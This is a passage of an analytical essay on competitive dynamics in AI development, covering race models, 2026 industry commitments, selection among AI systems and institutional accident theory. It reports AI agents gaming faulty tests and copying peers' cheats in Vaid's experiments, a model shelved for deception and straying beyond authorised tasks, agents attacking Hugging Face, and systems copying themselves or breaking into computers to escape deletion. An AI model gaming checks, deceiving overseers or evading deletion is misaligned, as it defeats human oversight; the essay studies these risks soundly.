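Developers in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties that remove the advantage of rushing, while those in an assurance game mainly need a way to check on each other. Which game they are in depends largely on what they believe about AI. A developer who expects a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers, has no reason to rush past a careful rival, but one who thinks the danger is slight and the prize enormous has a strong reason to. If the race includes one developer of each kind, the cautious one is right not to trust the other,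 and both rush.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the problem into a simple model. Each team has some capability at building AI and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The precautions of that team alone determine what happens next:

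disaster probability = 1 − winner's safety

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. With an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The follower can overtake by setting its safety just over 0.2 below the leader's, so it compares two values:

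letting the leader win = leader's safety × (1 − enmity)

overtaking = leader's safety − lead

| Leader's safety | Follower's value if the leader wins | Follower's value if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If the leader starts with full precautions, the follower does better by cutting its own and overtaking. The leader has to cut some precautions to get back in front, the follower cuts more, and so on. They stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.4, because the follower no longer gains by overtaking. Setting the two values equal gives the general rule that Armstrong and colleagues state:

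leader's safety = lead / enmity (or 1, if that is smaller)

So the leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The same team would have won if neither had cut safety, and both would have been better off. The race lowers the leader's expected value from 1 to 0.4 and the follower's from 0.5 to 0.2.

Halving enmity to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 has the same effect, which some people take as a reason to race harder.

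### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
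| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Extra teams increase the risk here because they leave the winner a smaller lead. The expected gap between the best two falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. But extra teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

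The more surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Someone could use this result to argue against openness between AI companies.

However, the model covers only information about capability. In an assurance game, developers need information about each other's precautions, and having that information makes them safer. Real disclosures tend to mix the two kinds. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The oversight measure should reassure a rival, but the other two could alarm it.

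Competition can also keep safety information from the public. METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

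### What the model assumes

Armstrong and colleagues assume that fewer precautions mean a higher chance of disaster, and that a team that takes none is certain to cause one. The 60% therefore measures how much of the available safety the teams give up under the model's assumptions, and isn't an estimate of the real risk from AI.

The model also treats every precaution as a loss of speed. In practice, some precautions make a product better, such as those that stop an agent from deleting its users' files. A reader's comment on the forum page *ai arms race* makes this objection, arguing that teams will have to be safe in some respects for their AI to work in the real world. The objection is a good one, but customers are much less likely to reward precautions against a rare catastrophe than precautions against everyday mistakes. The comment also makes the good suggestion of adding a government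 regulator to the model.

Another assumption is that the race has a single finish line and the first to cross it gets everything. If a company that is a month late loses only a month's sales, it has much less reason to cut corners. Leading AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and none has won permanently. The model would fit better if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a small lead became permanent.

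In other ways the model may be too optimistic. It excludes enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The rule for the leader's safety also describes only the best stable result, and others are worse. If the follower had already abandoned all precautions, the leader couldn't raise its safety above 0.2 without losing, and the risk would be 80%.

The model also leaves out honest mistakes. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 65%, even if there is no enmity between them. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone.

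### Commitments dropped, kept and delayed

AI companies have behaved roughly as the model predicts in some respects but not others. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's report *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Steven Pinker also signed, so the signatories evidently did not all believe that AI will kill everyone.

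Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he thinks it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't. Rivals can't rely on this as they could on a binding commitment, because Anthropic alone would decide when the condition was met.

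Amodei also says that competition can improve safety. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trade-off is a bad one. He argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to pursue it too, and that the safety practices it spreads are still woefully inadequate.

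OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company holding back a product. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's account mentioned more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A follower that cared only about winning would have released the model anyway. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision may not have delayed it much. An agent that deceives its users would also have been hard to sell.

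Company leaders have called for everyone to slow down together. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months similar agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

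Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take without falling behind competitors. The second may need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

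Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader has an obvious interest in freezing everyone's position. But in the model, the leader can also take precautions with the least risk of losing the race, so its call for caution could be both self-interested and sincere.

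There is good evidence that Amodei's concern is sincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to "How do we win?" This is one person's account of old meetings, but it illustrates how someone who thinks mainly about competition can respond to a proposal for joint caution.

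President Trump and six AI companies then signed a voluntary accord in late September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an agreement could help developers in an assurance game if they could see each other keeping it, but it would do little in a prisoner's dilemma because it has no penalties.

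Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving future ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could become longer.

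For the law, however, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This wait, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors, is about four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted alone. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first step, so fear of competitors may not explain the whole gap. But one would expect such a gap from a developer that wants to be careful and isn't sure its rivals will be.

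Companies also need to agree on what to limit. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss.

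Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. This is another example of Goodhart's law, since companies are under pressure to exploit the proxy.

These episodes are evidence against the bleakest account of the race, in which competition removes all precautions. But the voluntary delays last weeks, and much longer ones may be necessary. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which they think could take decades.

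### Rivalry between states

A government can force companies in its own country to slow down, but no one has the same power over rival governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

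*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) distinguishes three dangers for a country that races: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of the winning AI.

War could start partly because AI systems are harder to assess than planes and missiles, which are fairly easy to count. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win. A government might also attack because it expects its rival to become unbeatable. Rendall and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely for now, since leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think the risk would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

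Some people argue that fear of losing control is a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States build a healthy lead and later give up part of it for safety. The race model supports part of this argument, because a larger lead allows more precautions. But the model takes the size of the lead as given. A country trying to increase its lead may alarm its rival into trying harder, which would raise enmity and might leave the lead no larger. Rendall and colleagues add that the leading country must be willing to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

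They also question whether the two countries are racing to superintelligence at all. They find that China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to get there first, at least in public. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. They think American technology companies and officials are largely responsible for the idea of a race.

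Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and Chinese companies are competing to build better models. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, this is closer to an assurance game than many Americans believe, and talk of an inevitable race could make both sides hurry. Even modest contact would then be useful. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

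### Technologies that rivals held back

Rivals have sometimes agreed to restrain a technology, and the results depended heavily on what each could see the other doing.

- **Atomic energy.** In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected this offer, the Baruch Plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949.
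- **Missile defence.** In 1972 the same two countries agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. The limits lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. Satellites could see the large radars and launch sites that a forbidden system would have needed.
- **Biological weapons.** Also in 1972, governments agreed to ban biological weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed and secretly expanded its programme, which Russia's president admitted 20 years later.
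- **Gene splicing.** In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied, although they were competing for discoveries, and resumed under safety guidelines about two years later.

These cases show that competition doesn't always prevent restraint. We can't estimate from them how often restraint succeeds, because a list of famous agreements leaves out the many technologies that nobody tried to restrain. People also gave up less in these cases than they would with AI. The biologists lost a couple of years, and biological weapons had limited military use for countries that already had nuclear ones. Giving up superintelligence would mean giving up what its developers expect to be the most profitable and powerful technology ever built.

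It is less clear whether AI would be easy to inspect. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that restricts computing power. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Verifying such an agreement would be like verifying the missile treaty, since large data centres are hard to hide. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, and Rendall and colleagues expect that people could eventually build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Inspectors would then face a problem more like that of biological weapons.

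Rivals can also share safety technology without limiting what else they do. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Neither side wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. Rendall and colleagues compare this with AI alignment, where a country has good reason to give away its solutions. This would help most if the solutions caused little delay, because a method that doubled the time needed to train a model would still put its user behind.

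### What competition adds to the risk

The harm competition does by removing precautions depends on how dangerous AI would be without them. Suppose the two teams in the race model still have a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, but a complete lack of precautions leads to disaster only 1% of the time. The follower now risks so little by cutting its precautions that it abandons them all. The leader's safety level is 0.2, half what it was in the earlier case, but the risk of disaster is just 0.8%.

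Suppose someone thinks careless development has a 50% chance of ending in existential catastrophe and careful development a 2% chance. If competition lowers the chance that developers will be careful from 90% to 50%, their overall estimate should rise from about 7% to 26%. Someone who puts the two chances at 0.1% and 0.01% should also raise their estimate, but only from about 0.02% to 0.06%.

A race between companies is therefore poor evidence that AI is dangerous. Companies also race to release phones and video games, and in the model, teams cut more precautions when the danger is small. A race is better evidence against the optimism of people who accept that careless development would be disastrous but expect developers to take as long as they need. Competition is no reason to raise a risk estimate that already assumes hurried development.

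War is an exception, because rivalry between states could cause a war even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted. A nuclear war over AI would be a global catastrophe, though not necessarily an existential one.

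## Selection among AI systems

Competition could also change AI without any developer deciding to cut corners. Companies and users try many AI systems, keep the ones that do well, and copy or build on them. Any trait that helps a system spread will tend to become common, whether or not anyone wants it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish, and that humanity could lose control of its future to them.

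A system is "selfish" in this argument if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. One of Hendrycks's examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats them both. The fluke then lives in the animal's liver. Because selfishness in this sense requires no planning, the argument doesn't depend on instrumental convergence.

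### The conditions for selection

Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of the three conditions for selection requires genes. Web browsers meet all three, since they differ, their makers build each version on the last, and people choose between them. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. AI systems meet the conditions too. Users adapt them to different jobs, developers reuse old designs and training data, and successful systems attract imitators.

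Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies may copy it. A company will also more readily switch off an AI that is easy to replace than one its daily operations depend on. After many such decisions, the systems still running will tend to be hard to switch off.

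### The Price equation

The Price equation, published by George Price in 1970, describes how the average of any trait changes from one round of copying to the next:

average *w* × change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Take a population of AI agents, some careless and some careful.

- *z* is the trait. It is 1 for a careless agent and 0 for a careful one, so average *z* is the share of careless agents.
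- *w* is fitness, the number of copies an agent has in the next round, including itself if people keep it.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if careless agents leave more copies than careful ones, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if carelessness makes no difference.
- Δ*z* is the average difference between an agent's copies and the agent itself. E(*w* × Δ*z*) averages this over all agents, giving more weight to those with more copies.

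Suppose 10% of agents are careless and spread 10% faster than the rest, so their fitness is 1.1 and the others' is 1. Average fitness is then 1.01. With two types, the covariance is the product of their shares and the difference in their fitness, or 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. If copies are exact, the last term is zero, so the careless share rises by 0.009 / 1.01, or about 0.009, from 10% to 10.9% in one round.

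If developers retrain the copies and a tenth of those made from careless agents become careful, the last term becomes 0.1 × 1.1 × (−0.1) = −0.011. This outweighs the covariance, so the careless share falls to 9.8% even though careless agents are still copied more.

Small differences compound over many rounds. The odds of an agent being careless start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each round. The table compares this case with one where the advantage is smaller and two where carelessness is penalised because people find and withdraw some of the careless agents every round.

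| Careless agents' advantage and penalty | Start | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 10% faster | 10% | 43% | 93% |
| Spread 1% faster | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Spread 10% faster, 5% withdrawn each round | 10% | 21% | 50% |
| Spread 10% faster, 15% withdrawn each round | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |

Careless agents decline instead of spreading if a penalty removes more than about 9% of them per round, while a weaker penalty only delays their spread. The time this takes depends on the length of a round. Fifty rounds would take more than twelve years if each round meant a new model every three months, but less than two months if agents copied one another daily.

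Hendrycks writes that Lewontin's conditions make AI risk "a question of degree". That is true, but almost everything in the table depends on the degree and direction of selection. The Price equation is an arithmetic identity that holds for every population, including those in which carelessness dies out, so it doesn't establish that careless AI systems spread faster. That depends on how developers and customers behave.

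Hendrycks's main evidence is the history of AI. The chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas today's systems learn for themselves and even their makers don't fully understand them. Developers accepted this loss of transparency because the newer systems worked much better. This shows that they will give up a safety property for performance, though not that they would accept a system that deceived them.

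The broad definition of selfishness also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds. Hendrycks says an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, spreadsheet software that replaced bookkeepers would count as selfish too. AI that is selfish in this sense will plausibly become common, but existential risk requires something much worse, such as systems that people can't remove even when they want to.

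### Dogs, cats and AI models

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet many breeds became gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. In terms of the Price equation, the breeders' preferences made the covariance between aggression and number of puppies negative.

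Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models are more clearly domesticated, because people decide which ones to train, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Developers also have reasons to weed out models that deceive them or seem to seek power.

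Hendrycks anticipated this reply and thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection helps little here. Companies in a race choose what keeps them competitive, so their choices may not reflect what they would ideally want. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers prefer safe airlines, regulators set standards, and failures are expensive. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

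Airlines learned from many crashes, each of which was public and left the rest of the industry intact. AI companies can learn from everyday failures in the same way, but they may not get to try again after an existential catastrophe. Boudry and Friederich also stress that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight.

Domestic animals can also have traits that no breeder wanted. Pugs have trouble breathing because people selected them for flat faces. If carelessness makes an AI agent faster, customers who notice only the speed could spread carelessness in the same way, by choosing the faster agents. The comparison with dogs is therefore a better answer to the claim that AI will evolve a drive to dominate than to the claim that it will become careless.

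AI developers may already have accidentally selected for at least one odd trait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) mentions a feedback loop that made several models fixate on creatures, which OpenAI explained in a post called "Where the Goblins Came From". A fondness for goblins is harmless and easy to spot, but a tendency to hide mistakes would be harmful and hard to spot.

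### When the comparison with animals would fail

The comparison depends on people being able to recognise the traits they are selecting. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that they can. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails badly once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If the model handles 100 million tasks a day, it will fail badly about 100 times a day.

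Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes. But an advanced AI might work out what its developers are testing for, which a dog can't do. Boudry and Friederich think this argument is close to circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They see no reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing. This is a good objection to the claim that selection creates selfishness. However, selfishness could also come from a flaw in training and persist because selection fails to remove it.

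People also have to remain the breeders. AI already does a growing share of the work of building new AI, and it could eventually choose which successors to keep. Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI directing its own evolution would use foresight, unlike natural selection. But dogs became gentle because their breeders wanted gentle dogs, and foresight alone would not lead an AI with other aims to select for gentleness.

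Another difference is that people don't breed dogs to be cleverer than their owners. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues' worry that selecting AI for cognitive ability will close "the very gap that enables human control". He answers that chess engines have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. That is true, but chess engines only choose moves, and companies want AI agents that can use computers and spend money.

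The comparison would fail most clearly if AI systems began to reproduce without permission, as domestic animals do when they go feral. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They later cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and others in which systems broke into computers to do so. Evolution requires more than copying, because the copies must also differ in ways they pass on. But if people tried to delete such systems and missed a few, the survivors would tend to be those best at escaping deletion, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria.

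Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral but doubts that this would end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down the feral kind. This is plausible as long as the well-behaved systems are at least as capable as the feral ones and really are well behaved. The analogy with parasites is weaker, because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, while AI that could run its own power stations and factories would no longer need people. Boudry himself notes that humans drove several large Ice Age animals to extinction.

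Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, reports that Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Nobody has such control over open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and copy. Boudry compares the users of these models to the thousands of separate breeders who produced medieval crops. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would need a measurable way to tell when a system becomes able to evolve.

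### Vaid's experiments on copied cheating

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, five made by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and analysis before running it.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

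The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that supplied about 80% of the agents.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty record, told that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
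| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The 33% resulted mostly from one sentence, in which agents read that passing code would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents with an empty record cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record after Vaid removed it.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and supplies a method. The "accepted" label made copying much more common, which supports the permission explanation. But in one experiment most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which suggests that seeing a working method was often enough to prompt copying.

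The models differed greatly. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models cheat most may depend on the task.

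Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, the cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

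Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. Of the agents that were warned, 20% copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating can also start and spread without anyone planting it. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the proof checker, and fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents checked the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, though no person had alerted them to the problem.

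### Imitation without selection

Vaid's experiments show that AI agents imitate one another's cheating, but they don't show selection for cheating. Every position in Vaid's networks held one agent in every round, whatever that agent did, so cheating did not give an agent more copies. All agents therefore had the same fitness, and the Price equation's covariance term, which measures selection, was zero. The whole rise from 11% to 30% belongs to the equation's other term, which measures change within agents, because the agents changed their behaviour after seeing their neighbours' code.

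Hendrycks allows traits to pass between AI systems by imitation, and the cheat may have spread this way. To support his conclusion, it would also have to last, and in these experiments it mostly didn't. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so deleting the record and starting new agents would remove most of the effect. If selection had made cheating models widespread, new agents would cheat from the start.

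Evidence of selection would have to show that developers or customers keep and copy cheating models more than honest ones. Cheating rates alone can't show this, and the rates for newer models are mixed. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were among those that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, but in one of Vaid's experiments, two GPT-5.6 models cheated more than the older GPT-4.1 when the record contained no cheat that had been accepted.

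Imitation could still lead to selection if a company trained its next model on work that automatic checks had accepted. On Vaid's problems, correct code always failed the faulty test, so almost all of that training data would be code that cheated. Ordinary tests are right much more often, so the effect would be weaker, and Vaid leaves open whether it would produce lasting misbehaviour. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes further tests that the agents can't see, which would help in either case.

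## How institutions fail and hand over decisions

Keeping dangerous AI systems out of use takes organisations that notice problems and act on them. Two concerns about institutions don't depend on AI seeking power. Some people argue that organisations running complicated technology will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful their staff are. Others worry that even smoothly run governments and businesses may hand so many decisions to AI that people gradually lose their influence.

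### Accidents that nobody foresees

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. A light in the control room went out because the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. They also thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

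In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents like this are unavoidable in systems with two features. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways that designers didn't expect and operators can't quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where events follow one another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because engineers know what will happen if it breaks. A nuclear power station has both features, so small failures can combine in a way nobody imagined and spread before anyone works out what is wrong.

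Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal added as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, but operators of a tightly coupled one need to follow strict procedures at once, and Perrow thought no organisation could manage both.

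Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with few serious accidents. On American aircraft carriers, young sailors land planes about a minute apart on a moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. The researchers found that the crew normally obeyed rank, but at busy moments authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and admitted mistakes. In one often-told case, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, which a jet engine could have sucked in. Officers sent planes that were already in the air to land elsewhere, and the next day they publicly commended the sailor.

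The Berkeley researchers called these high-reliability organisations. But they chose organisations already known for their safety, so they couldn't tell how many others had followed the same practices and failed.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a long series of close calls. The arsenal should have been a good case for the optimists, because the armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war, and no such war had happened.

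On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his headlights.

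Another case fits Perrow's point about safety devices. The air force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar in Thule, Greenland, so that if the base went silent, the crew could report whether it still existed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, it might have caused the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent. Sagan also found that units played down their mistakes to protect their reputations, which made the mistakes harder to learn from. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

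Optimists can reply that somebody did stop the planes in Wisconsin, and that fighters taking off over America would not have been a war. The lack of an accidental war barely helps to distinguish a fairly safe system from one ten times as dangerous. If the chance of an accidental war was 0.1% a year, there was a 96% chance of getting through 45 years without one. If it was 1% a year, the chance was still 64%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

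### Technology that its makers don't understand

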